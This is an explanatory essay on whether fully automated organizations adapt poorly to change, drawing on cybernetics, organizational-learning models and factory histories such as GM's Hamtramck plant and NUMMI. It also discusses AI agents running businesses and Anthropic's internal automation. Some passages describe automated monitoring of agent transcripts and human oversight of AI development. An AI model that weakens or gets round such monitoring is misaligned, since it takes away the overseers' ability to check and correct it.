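# Do fully automated organizations lose adaptability, and what that means for AI agents

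## What do "adaptable" and "fully automated" mean for an organization?

In a fully automated organization, machines or software carry out and direct the routine work, so daily operation needs no people. Manufacturers have pursued this for decades, securities traders took it up once exchanges went electronic, and since 2025 AI systems have managed a few small businesses. Organizations automate mostly to cut costs. The worry is that people also did useful work nobody had written down, and that without them the organization runs well only until its circumstances change.

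A hypothetical plant machines aluminum pump housings. Robots load the metal blanks, machine tools cut them, a camera measures the result, and a scheduling program picks the next job. The plant runs through nights and weekends with nobody on the floor, and it makes housings more cheaply than any competitor with a staffed line. Then its largest customer asks for the same housing in cast iron. Cutting tools that used to last a shift break within an hour, and the camera rejects most of the housings. The scheduling program has no rule for either problem, so it keeps releasing jobs at the old rate. Every component is working as designed, but the plant can no longer reliably make good housings.

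How long that lasts depends on adaptability, which is how well and how fast an organization restores good performance after its conditions change in a way nobody set it up for. The change is a distribution shift, a machine learning term for a gap between the conditions a system was built, tuned or trained for and the conditions it now faces. Here the input changed, but the product or the market could just as easily have changed instead. The plant is also brittle, meaning it performs well within the expected range of conditions but its performance drops sharply outside it.

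Brittleness and adaptability are separate properties. A plant whose output drops to nothing on Monday and returns to normal by Wednesday is brittle but adaptable. A plant that loses a tenth of its output and never recovers it is neither brittle nor adaptable.

### Fifty products and the fifty-first

Flexibility is different again. It is the range of products, volumes or tasks a system can switch between without a redesign.

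Suppose the pump plant makes 50 different housings. For each one, its engineers have stored a cutting program, a fixture that holds the part, a list of tools and a set of dimensions for the camera to check. A tag on each pallet identifies the housing, the controller loads the matching program, and switching between housings takes four minutes in all. Engineers reasonably call this a flexible manufacturing system (FMS), which is a group of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic handling and meant to make many different parts.

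Now a customer orders a fifty-first housing, slightly wider than the robot's gripper can open. The plant has no program, fixture or dimensions for it. Somebody has to decide whether the order is worth the trouble, redesign the gripper, and write and test a program, which might take six weeks. The four-minute changeover applied only to products that the engineers had already worked out.

The boundary between flexibility and adaptability can move. If the fifty-first housing differs only in the spacing of its bolt holes, and the plant has software that writes cutting programs from drawings, the new part falls within the flexible range and nobody needs to redesign anything. A system with a very wide range can therefore seem adaptable for years, until it meets a case outside that range. An engineer can usually say in advance where a machine tool's range ends, but this is much harder with an AI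 system, which is one reason to distinguish the two terms.

### How to measure adaptability

Two measures describe how an organization responds to a single shock. The depth of the fall is the share of normal performance lost at the worst point, (*P*₀ − *P*ₘᵢₙ)/*P*₀, where *P*₀ is performance before the shock and *P*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest performance after it. The time to recover runs from the shock until performance is back near its old level, say 95 percent of *P*₀, and stays there.

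The size of the initial drop in output and the total output lost can rank the same two plants in opposite orders. Suppose one plant loses 70 percent of its output and recovers in 10 days, while another loses 20 percent and recovers in 60. If both recover in a straight line, the first loses 3.5 days' worth of normal output (0.7 × 10 ÷ 2) and the second loses 6 (0.2 × 60 ÷ 2). Someone who watched only the first week would wrongly judge the second plant more adaptable, because most of its losses come later.

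Recovery time includes the time it takes someone or something to notice the change, decide what to do, and then refit the organization, which means changing its rules, programs or plans to match the new conditions. In an unattended plant, noticing the change may take most of that time.

Many organizations go years without a clean shock to measure, so the cost of a changeover and the number of new products introduced per year are more practical indicators. For adaptability, the relevant cost is that of changing to something new, but a plant's records may show only cheap switches among products it already makes. The number of new products depends on what customers ask for. A plant with one ten-year contract introduces none, whether or not it could, so the number is informative only when comparing plants that face similar demand.

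Measuring adaptability also requires knowing who did the recovery work. If the pump plant is back at full output in two days because a dozen engineers flew in, the firm was adaptable but its automated part was not. If we leave out the human hours, we will credit the machines with the engineers' work.

### Four kinds of work

"Automated" can refer to at least four kinds of work that machines might take over in any operation. In the pump plant, carrying out tasks means loading, cutting and measuring. Handling exceptions means dealing with a broken tool or a late delivery. Redesigning the process means working out new cutting speeds for cast iron, or a new gripper. Choosing goals means deciding whether to be in the cast-iron business at all.

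"Fully automated" has usually referred only to how tasks are carried out. A lights-out factory, for instance, is a plant, or part of one, that runs for long periods with nobody on the production floor. *Lights-out factory*, a page by Siemens, which sells software for such plants, describes people who are still part of the organization, overseeing the work remotely and receiving alerts when they need to step in. It also acknowledges that this arrangement is easy for one standard product on a fixed schedule and gets harder as product variants multiply.

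If a lights-out factory adapts badly, the absence of people on the floor is only one possible explanation, because people were still responsible for redesigning it. There may have been too few of them, they may have been too far away, or the machines may have been too expensive to change regardless of who was in charge. Factories that automated only the tasks are also an uncertain guide to newer systems in which software handles exceptions and redesign too. Those systems could adapt better or worse than the factories did.

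### AI agents and the software around them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. An agent that keeps a café stocked might check the sales records, find that the coffee will run out on Thursday, write to the supplier, learn from the reply that the price has gone up, and then choose between paying it, looking elsewhere and changing the menu. No engineer stored that sequence in advance, which is the main reason to think an agent might cope with a fifty-first product when the pump plant's controller could not.

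The model does this with a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and controls what information it receives. If the café agent's harness passes along only weekly sales totals, even a very capable model can't detect a collapse in demand on Monday until the end of the week. A rigid harness can therefore make an organization rigid even when the model is good. But much of a harness is text and ordinary code, and an engineer can change some of it in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a gripper.

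In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Duet distinguishes an agent's autonomy in deciding how to pursue a goal from its authority to act across a company's systems. An agent might determine that the café should drop its lunch menu but lack permission to drop it. It then needs a way to escalate, which means passing the decision from an automated process to a person or a separate process.

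In an organization run by agents, the agents would do the manager's work of setting prices, ordering stock, dealing with suppliers and hiring staff. Duet describes agents already doing this in a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café. A larger organization might have an agent for each department and another to coordinate them, with people doing the physical work and an owner setting the goal. Its agents would quite likely all run on the same model, which creates a risk of correlated failure, where many units fail at once because they share a design, a model or a strategy. For example, fifty copies of one model could all misread a strange market in the same way on the same day, whereas fifty human buyers will misread it in different ways and some may get it right.

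### How far firms had automated by late 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is not a typical firm because its staff build the tool they use and software is unusually easy to check by machine.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, is dated October 26. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covers an updated version of the filing and reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. It also reports that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the 90 percent figure in its headline on October 27.

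Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written when Claude's share of the code was just over 80 percent, describes engineers who are still there but now direct and review instead of typing code. Some of the reviewing is also being automated. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates from its own retrospective test that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

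Code volume is a poor measure of useful work. When it was 8 times the 2024 level, Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output as they would manage without AI. An outside estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is lower but measures something different. After about 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). These figures have different baselines, so their ratio is not meaningful. Still, a gap this large is what one would expect if writing code had stopped being the bottleneck and judgment, review or computing power had taken its place.

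Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the metric, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the results. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention; at AL4 people only supervise. In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5. The ratings come from about 15,000 sampled tasks. Claude models studied the tasks and assigned the levels, so the 26 percent is Claude's estimate of its own role.

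Automation has advanced further in carrying out tasks toward a fixed goal than in other kinds of work. For example, Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

Exception handling is also becoming more automated. In one case Anthropic describes, training jobs started crashing by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. Given little more than access to the computing cluster, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. But an engineer had noticed the problem and handed it to Claude, so the process was not fully automated. Supervision of the agents is already mostly automatic. According to IT之家, one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts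 of agent activity a week for closer inspection, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

The best example of redesign is a research project in which Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the new method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

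People still choose the goals. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about goals, and Europa Press reports that the company does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Understanding may be the weaker of those two safeguards. One employee Anthropic quotes describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

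There is less data on organizations outside the AI companies, and it shows less about who handles which work. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* summarizes an earlier analysis of the company's customers, which classed nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude as automated. That figure covers only the requests businesses send to one AI model, and a firm could automate all of them and still leave every exception, redesign and choice of goal to its staff.

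## Why might an organization without people adapt more slowly?

The pump plant failed on cast iron because its scheduling program had no rule for it. An engineer could have written that rule in advance, along with rules for late castings and a dirty camera lens, but no engineer can list everything that might happen. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control in machines, animals and organizations), worked out the limits of what a fixed set of responses can handle. His result is the oldest of four arguments for expecting an organization without people to adapt more slowly. The others concern how organizations learn, who revises the rules, and how much time anyone has to intervene in a fast process.

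### Enough responses for the disturbances

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described a game between two players, D and R, who share a table of letters. D picks a row, then R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. D represents disturbances from outside, and R represents a regulator such as a thermostat, a pilot or a plant's control software. In the first table, every row and every column contains one *a*, so R can always win.

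In a table with nine rows and three columns, where no letter appears twice in the same column, R has to switch to a new column for each row to keep getting the same letter. After three rows R has used every column, so the fourth row must give a second letter. Over all nine rows, R gets at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the minimum is *r*/*c*. On a logarithmic scale, this is the law of requisite variety: the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

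If only one outcome is acceptable, three responses can deal with at most three of the nine disturbances. A regulator that never varies its response deals with only one. The pump plant's scheduler was close to this kind of regulator, because it kept releasing jobs at the old rate.

Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to people as much as to machines. Ashby stressed that it is a mathematical theorem, so no invention can overturn it. A machinist is a better regulator than a control program only if she has more useful responses (slowing the cut, changing the tool, telephoning the foundry) or can tell more disturbances apart, since a regulator has to know what the disturbance is before choosing a response. Software with as many useful responses and equally good information would do just as well.

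It also depends on the rule against repeated letters. If a letter can appear up to *k* times in a column, one response can cover *k* disturbances, and the minimum drops to *r*/(*kc*). A plant can raise *k* by holding spare stock or accepting looser tolerances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later commentary on the law, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. A plant may also need few responses if many outcomes are acceptable in its market.

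The table lists every disturbance in advance, but adaptability means handling disturbances nobody listed. The law therefore explains brittleness better than it explains slow adaptation, because it describes how much a fixed set of responses can cover and not how long it takes to add a new one.

Good regulation can delay that step by hiding the need for it. Ashby imagined choosing between two water baths by looking at a day's temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the heat and cold that reached it. Likewise, if control software corrects for tool wear, the housings stay the right size until the correction reaches its limit, and a manager who watches only their size gets no warning before then. Better control delays the warning further, unless somebody also tracks how much the software is correcting.

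### Refinement crowds out search

Even an organization that notices a change needs some idea of what to do instead. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) argues that organizations tend to run short of such ideas because they learn from their own results. They can exploit, by refining and carrying out what they already do, or explore, by searching and experimenting. The benefits of exploitation come sooner, more reliably and closer to the people doing it. As an organization gets better at an activity, the activity also becomes more beneficial, so the organization puts more effort into it and improves further. A firm can therefore become so good at an inferior method that a superior one looks worse whenever anyone tries it.

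That argument applies even without automation, but automation probably strengthens it. Engineers can spend years cutting seconds from a fixed process and measure every gain, while an experiment on an unattended line reduces output immediately and they may learn nothing from it.

March also built a simulation of how an organization and its members learn from each other. Reality is a list of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1, that nobody observes directly. Fifty members start with random beliefs about these facts, and may have no belief about some of them. The organization's shared beliefs, procedures and norms make up its "code" (not software), which starts out blank. In each period, members who disagree with the code about a fact may adopt its belief, and the code may move toward the majority view of the members who are currently right about more facts than the code is.

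The members and the code gradually converge on the same beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stops. When members adopt the code's beliefs quickly, this happens sooner and the organization ends up with less knowledge, because the code can change only in response to members who disagree with it.

The consequences are worse when reality changes. In one set of runs, each fact had a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period. When the membership was fixed, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance. When each member also had a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different.

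A machine that follows its program exactly is like a member who adopts the code instantly and completely, so an organization made up of such machines should be especially prone to this decay. But the simulated members are only lists of 30 numbers, and the result does not depend on their being human. The decay also happens with all 50 of them still in place. A steady supply of disagreement protects the organization, and software might provide that by trying alternatives and measuring the results, which the simulated members could not do. How the members are organized matters too. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later paper that builds on the simulation, emphasizes that a well-organized group can learn in situations where isolated individuals cannot.

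The people who keep an organization learning may look like its weakest performers. In March's model, when some members adopted the organization's beliefs quickly and others slowly, the slow learners contributed most of the gains from variety, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. A manager cutting costs based on individual performance would remove the slow learners first.

Mahroum (2025), in *Will AI Kill the Firm?*, argues that AI is dissolving the boundary between exploration and exploitation. In drug discovery, algorithms search for new molecules while modeling how to make them at scale. In marketing, AI systems design, test and adjust campaigns in real time. If this holds generally, the tradeoff that has constrained firms for decades is weakening. But the essay offers examples instead of measurements, and the marketing example is a narrow kind of search, since a system can test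 a thousand advertisements for aluminum housings without finding out that customers want cast iron.

### When the people who revised the rules leave

The simulation suggests a more specific worry about software. In a staffed version of the pump plant, workers would keep the procedures up to date. For example, an operator finds that the listed cutting speed makes castings from a new foundry vibrate. She lowers it and tells the next shift, and eventually an engineer corrects the instruction sheet. When the firm automates, its programmers copy the sheet as it stands that month, including years of such corrections, but the plant no longer has the operators whose knowledge it uses.

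This works well at first, since the program never forgets a step and performs equally well at any hour. Problems arise when the next foundry is different. Nobody is standing close enough to hear the vibration, and the engineers may not remember why the program slows down on one cut, so they hesitate to change that line. The operators who remain also get less practice, which is one of the problems that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation".

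Keeping a few experts on staff helps less if they all think alike. In March's simulation, newcomers arrived with beliefs unrelated to the organization's accepted beliefs, and he pointed out that recruits whose beliefs were closer to those would be a much poorer source of new ideas. A firm that keeps only the engineers who built its system, and hires replacements because they know that system, is choosing people who already think much as it does.

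Writing knowledge into software can also speed up change. A corrected line of code reaches 40 machines at once, while retraining their operators might take months. Long-serving operators take unwritten knowledge with them when they retire, but a program can still be inspected. The harm therefore comes from losing the people who found the errors and corrected the rules, and a firm can keep those people when it automates the work.

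### No time to step in

The first three arguments are about the slow work of noticing a change and responding to it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems that fail too quickly for anyone to respond. His normal accident theory came out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on normal accident theory, distinguishes complexity from tight coupling. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system allows delays and substitutions, including ones its designers never planned. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US patient-safety site, defines a tightly coupled process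 as time-dependent, so people can't just stop and think.

When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, an unusual combination of faults spreads before anyone understands it. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, though the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. According to Perrow, all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. The people on duty were in effect following a program, and a newcomer with a fresh view corrected them, much as in the simulation of organizational learning.

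A system that is both tightly coupled and complex is hard to organize. Tight coupling favors central control, because the process is fast and only those at the top can see all of it. But the system also needs local control, because its faults can combine in odd ways that only the people close to the equipment can make sense of. Perrow found that designers and managers usually err toward central control. Automation can push them further in that direction by moving decisions into one program and removing the people who might have understood the local problem.

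The theory fits most factories poorly. Perrow classes most manufacturing, including assembly lines, as linear, so a failure in the middle of the line does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Accidents there usually come from a single preventable fault. He classes financial systems, by contrast, as complex and tightly coupled. Automation and tight coupling are also separate choices. A fully automated plant with two days' worth of parts stored between machines is loosely coupled, while a fully staffed line whose parts arrive minutes before they are needed is tightly coupled. Firms often choose both because slack costs money.

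The theory also concerns accidents, not lasting changes in a market. Tight coupling mainly makes the initial fall deeper. It lengthens recovery only if the fall destroys something that takes time to replace, such as a reactor, a customer or the firm's capital.

### Firms full of people are slow too

All four arguments implicitly compare an automated organization with one in which attentive people notice changes and respond sensibly, but real firms are often nothing like that.

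The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known explanation, structural inertia. Customers, investors and courts favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do this, an organization has to repeat its routines, and routines that repeat reliably are hard to change. The organizations that survive therefore tend to be inert. Hannan and Freeman called an organization inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its conditions change, so a firm that needs two years to reorganize may adapt fast enough for the cement industry but not for fashion.

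*Age-Related Structural Inertia* makes inertia measurable by treating each possible way of organizing a firm as a point in space and dividing the distance a firm moves by the time it takes. A firm shows inertia if this speed falls as it ages. The paper models the slowdown as a result of cultural resistance to change, which depends on people. An automated organization might avoid that resistance, or it might accumulate old software that slows it down just as much.

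Dorothy Leonard-Barton reached a related conclusion in 1992 from 20 projects to develop new products and processes at five firms. A firm's main strengths consist of its technical systems, skills, managerial systems and underlying values, and these same strengths become "core rigidities" when a project needs something else. Only the technical systems are machinery, and some of the rigidity can come from people. Skilled staff may defend the technology they have mastered, and managers may judge a new product by standards that suit the old one. Replacing these people with automation could remove some of this resistance and make the firm more adaptable in this respect.

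Mahroum gives several familiar examples of companies with human staff failing to adapt. Kodak invented digital photography but kept a structure suited to an age when pictures were expensive. Nokia dominated phone hardware but missed the shift to digital platforms. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, collapsed when streaming arrived. All three had plenty of people who could see what was happening. These famous failures were chosen after the fact, so they show that staffed firms can be very rigid but not how often they are. In the same essay, Mahroum credits Toyota with becoming less rigid and more responsive by giving factory workers more power, which suggests that how much authority people have matters as well as how many there are.

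A fair test would compare automated organizations with staffed ones that face the same change in the same industry. It would also count the failures in both groups, because an automated factory's closure after a bad year is weak evidence of poor adaptability if half of its staffed competitors closed too.

### What slow refitting costs

An invented example shows how the savings from automation trade off against slow adaptation. Suppose the right setting for some process, such as a price or a cutting speed, drifts by *d* in the same direction every period. The organization refits its setting every *T* periods, making it exactly right, and leaves it unchanged in between. The loss in each period is the square of the gap between the setting in use and the right one.

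Just after a refit the gap is 0, then *d*, then 2*d*, up to (*T* − 1)*d*. Averaging the squares gives

average loss = *d*²(*T* − 1)(2*T* − 1)/6.

The automated organization refits every 12 periods, saves 10 per period in running costs, and has an average loss of about 42.2*d*². The staffed one refits every 4 periods, saves nothing, and has an average loss of about 3.5*d*².

| Drift per period (*d*) | Automated: loss minus saving | Staffed: loss | Cheaper |
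|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 − 10 = −7.4 | 0.2 | Automated |
| 0.51 | 11.0 − 10 = 1.0 | 0.9 | About equal |
| 1 | 42.2 − 10 = 32.2 | 3.5 | Staffed |

At low drift, automation is clearly the better choice, and a firm that had seen only low drift would be right to automate. When drift quadruples from 0.25 to 1, the loss grows 16-fold and far outweighs the saving.

The formula has no term for people. If the automated organization refitted every 7 periods instead of every 12, its average loss at *d* = 1 would be 13. Subtracting the saving of 10 would leave a net loss of 3, slightly less than the staffed organization's 3.5. The harm comes from slow refitting, so we need to explain what determines the refitting interval *T*.

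The kind of change matters as much as its size. Suppose the right setting still moves by 1 each period, but up or down at random. The movements partly cancel out, so the expected average loss falls to (*T* − 1)/2, which is 5.5 for the automated organization and 1.5 for the staffed one. Automation, with its saving of 10, now comes out well ahead. An automated firm could therefore do well through years of random change, conclude that it copes well with change in general, and then suffer heavy losses when changes no larger than before all go in the same direction.

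The example optimistically assumes that every refit is free and works perfectly. If refits have a cost, the best interval between them balances that cost against the loss from drift, and grows roughly with the cube root of the cost. For the same drift, tripling the interval from 4 periods to 12 makes sense only if a refit costs about 30 times as much. An organization that waits three times as long as its competitors therefore has either much more expensive refits or another problem, such as failing to notice the drift or having nobody available to act on it.

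### Three explanations for a rigid plant

Suppose a highly automated plant takes a year to recover from a change that its competitors handle in four months. One explanation is that nobody was there to notice the problem, think of an alternative or revise the program. If so, adding operators or engineers with the authority to change things should shorten the recovery, even if the machines stay the same. Records of past recoveries should also show people doing work that the software could not.

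Another possible explanation is that the equipment was hard to change. A machine that can drill only one design of engine block is equally hard to rebuild whether ten people work beside it or a thousand. If so, fully staffed plants with the same equipment should recover just as slowly, and hiring more people should barely help. Equipment that is easier to change should speed up recovery without more staff.

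Bad management of the automation may also explain slower adaptation. The owners may have automated a process before they understood it, left no budget for changes, or ignored engineers who warned them. If so, plants with the same machines and similar staffing should differ widely between firms in how quickly they adapt, and new management should speed up adaptation without new equipment or more workers. Waiting much longer between refits than the cost of refitting can justify would also be evidence of bad management.

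A before-and-after study of one plant can rarely separate these explanations, because firms tend to buy the machines, cut the staff and reorganize the management at about the same time. Comparisons between plants with the same equipment but different staffing are more informative, as are cases where a firm changes only one factor. Even those comparisons can mislead, because firms prefer to automate where demand is steady. Automated plants may adapt badly partly because they have had little practice.

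The explanations can also overlap. A firm that dismisses the engineers who maintained its programs lacks people because of bad management. If a competent manager could have kept those engineers and still made most of the savings, the rigidity was avoidable and is weak evidence about automation itself.

Whether AI agents would have the same problem depends heavily on which explanation is right. Fixed machinery is the least likely of the three to apply to them, since an agent's instructions are easy to rewrite. Bad management could apply fully. If the missing people were the cause, the outcome depends on whether agents can notice changes and revise rules as well as those people did. It also depends on whether many agents running on the same model would disagree often enough to catch one another's mistakes.

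## What happened in factories and warehouses built to run with few people?

A highly automated plant can fail for reasons unrelated to adaptability. In a failed launch, the plant never works well, even in the conditions its owners planned for. In a demand failure, the plant works but customers buy too little to pay for it. A plant has failed to adapt only if it once worked, its conditions changed, and it recovered poorly. Most of the famous cases are failed launches or demand failures. The demand failures are harder to judge, because a plant that could have shrunk cheaply or switched to another product might have survived.

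### General Motors and its robots

General Motors (GM) made the most expensive attempt. Roger Smith, who became chief executive in 1981, thought GM's main problem was the cost of labor. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business teaching case, quotes his warning to the autoworkers' union that with every extra dollar in wages, "a thousand more robots start looking more practical." But *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) puts direct labor at only 10 percent of GM's total costs, compared with 70 percent for purchased parts.

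The showpiece was the Hamtramck assembly plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, a summary of press reports from the time, lists a cost of $500 million, 260 robots and 50 driverless carts for carrying parts. University of Texas' *Results*, which relies on a 1991 article in *The Economist*, reports that some robots smashed cars or dismembered each other, and others fitted the wrong equipment. The carts often broke down. Hamtramck still had workers to correct the robots, but the monitoring computers produced more data than anyone had time to read, so the corrections came too late. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity.

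The best-known story about Hamtramck is that its robots painted each other instead of the cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* traces it to a reasonable source, the book *Rude Awakening* by the automotive analyst Maryann Keller, and says she saw this herself. Keller also described lines that stopped for hours while technicians debugged software, and computers that sent the wrong instructions, so body parts ended up on the wrong cars.

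GM probably spent tens of billions of dollars on automation, but there is no good evidence that it spent $90 billion. Lean Blog's *GM's CEO Roger Smith Thought Toyota Had Magic* (2016) gives that figure for ten years of spending. In 1986, GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said the company had spent $45 billion on its automotive business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989. Together these come to about $80 billion for the whole car business, and Helper and Henderson say the $45 billion covered acquisitions as well as automation.

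GM's Hamtramck plant failed to work as planned at launch, even though its market and products had not changed. The University of Texas's *Failure Reasons* attributes this to the pace of automation, which gave GM's managers and workers too little time to master the new machines. Ford and Chrysler, which were close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s, had to automate more slowly and avoided the same chaos.

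The plant recovered after people fixed a process that the machines could not. Plant manager Larry Tibbitts told IndustryWeek that removing the unproved and misapplied technology helped by itself, but that the key was involving the employees. From 1989, assemblers could examine new designs before production in a 20,000-square-foot area, and their comments led to almost 300 changes to two new Cadillac models. Between 1986 and 1991, productivity rose 65 percent and defects per vehicle fell 73 percent. These figures overstate the recovery because they come from a profile celebrating an award and start from a terrible year.

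The technology of the day was also part of the problem. Machine Design's *On the Chevy Volt production line* describes a return visit to Hamtramck decades later, when several makes of car were coming down one line and guided vehicles had become commonplace. GM now calls the plant Factory Zero, and in 2026 it installed about 50 more robot arms there, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026).

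GM came closer to a factory without people in Saginaw, Michigan, where it put $52 million of equipment in a small plant with only 42 workers over two shifts. But GM designed the plant to test new technology, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence of how well such a plant would run when it had to earn a profit.

GM's clearest failure to adapt in this period happened at headquarters. The company spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. By 1985, internal reports showed that four years of heavy spending had not changed the Japanese cost advantage. Many people at GM could see the problem, but nobody with the power to change course did so. The board kept approving the plans, and one retired member told the Tuck School of Business that "unanimity on this board is assumed."

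### NUMMI, where GM used fewer robots

GM also co-owned a plant that took the opposite approach. New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, began building small cars in December 1984 in a California factory that GM had closed two years earlier. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) describes the plant as relatively "low tech". Its body shop had 170 robots, but the plant was less automated than a typical GM plant making compact cars. Mark Hogan, the senior GM manager there, said that small cars didn't earn enough to justify more equipment, and that Toyota was conservative about automation "so we can stay flexible."

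About 85 percent of NUMMI's hourly workers came from the old factory, one of the worst in GM for productivity and quality. The old factory needed 43.1 hours of labor per car in 1978, while NUMMI needed 20.8 in 1986, not far behind the 18.0 at its sister plant in Japan. These raw figures exaggerate the difference because the cars and equipment differed. After adjustments for welding automation, car size and similar factors, NUMMI needed 19.6 hours and a comparable GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 30.8. According to Adler, that made NUMMI more productive than any other GM plant; the University of Texas account says only that it matched the high-tech ones. In either case, GM's much larger spending on robots had not made its high-tech plants more productive than NUMMI.

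NUMMI also faced a real change in conditions, which makes it more informative than Hamtramck. Its first car, the Chevrolet Nova, sold badly. During 1987 managers slowed the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78, cutting the production rate by 31 percent. This left the plant with 264 more workers than it needed, but NUMMI had promised not to lay anyone off except in a severe crisis. It assigned 100 of them to preparing for the next model and to improvement projects, and rotated workers through the other 164 places, giving each worker 128 hours of training.

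The next model, the Geo Prizm, arrived in late 1988. J.D. Power's customer surveys found 117 problems per 100 vehicles from the plant in 1989, 145 in 1990, and 117 again in 1991. Adler connects the 1990 increase to several new suppliers whose parts needed refinement. There are no matching figures for a heavily automated plant going through the same change, so we can't say how much the staffing contributed to the 1991 recovery.

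NUMMI adapted well, but it ran at under 59 percent of capacity in 1988 and had still not broken even in 1991. The no-layoff promise made its workers a fixed cost, just as robots would have been. But unlike idle welding robots, surplus workers could prepare for the next car.

The old factory performed terribly even though it had 5,700 workers when it closed, so the number of people can't explain NUMMI's advantage. The bigger change was in who revised the rules. The old factory had employed 82 industrial engineers to define how workers did their jobs, while NUMMI had none and its teams wrote their own instructions. The teams had to follow these instructions to the second, but they were also expected to keep improving them. Toyota had also designed a car that was easy to build, and many workers had been unemployed for two years and were afraid of losing their jobs again. George Nano, who led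 the union's bargaining committee, thought fear was not enough of an explanation, since plenty of other plants had laid people off without seeing such an improvement.

GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently, although it had a working example at the NUMMI plant in California. Helper and Henderson repeat a story from the consultant Jeffrey Liker about a GM manager whose superiors told him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this was crazy, because the photographs would not capture the workers' motivation or their relationship with management. A company can buy the same machines as a competitor and still lack the motivation and working relationships that help the competitor adapt.

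### Tesla's Model 3 and Adidas's Speedfactories

Tesla repeated some of GM's mistakes thirty years later. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wanted a factory so automated that the company internally called it the "alien dreadnought", according to Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023). Tesla had planned to build 5,000 of its Model 3 sedans a week by the end of 2017 and fell far short. In April 2018 Musk told CBS News that the company had ripped out a complex network of conveyor belts because it was not working. He also admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake. Tesla added an assembly line in a large tent beside the factory, and in the last week of June it built just over 5,000 Model 3s.

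This was also a failed launch. Customers had ordered the cars, and Tesla was building the design it had planned for. Tesla fixed the line within about six months of missing its target, which is fast for a car factory, by having people change or replace the machinery. The firm was fairly adaptable even though its automated line was brittle. Tesla did not abandon automation afterward, and by 2023 it described its lines as more than 75 percent automated.

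The Speedfactories are harder to classify. Adidas built these two highly automated shoe plants, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, partly to make small batches close to its customers and respond faster to changing tastes. In November 2019 it announced that it would close both by April 2020 and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia. It said this would make better use of existing capacity and give it more flexibility in product design.

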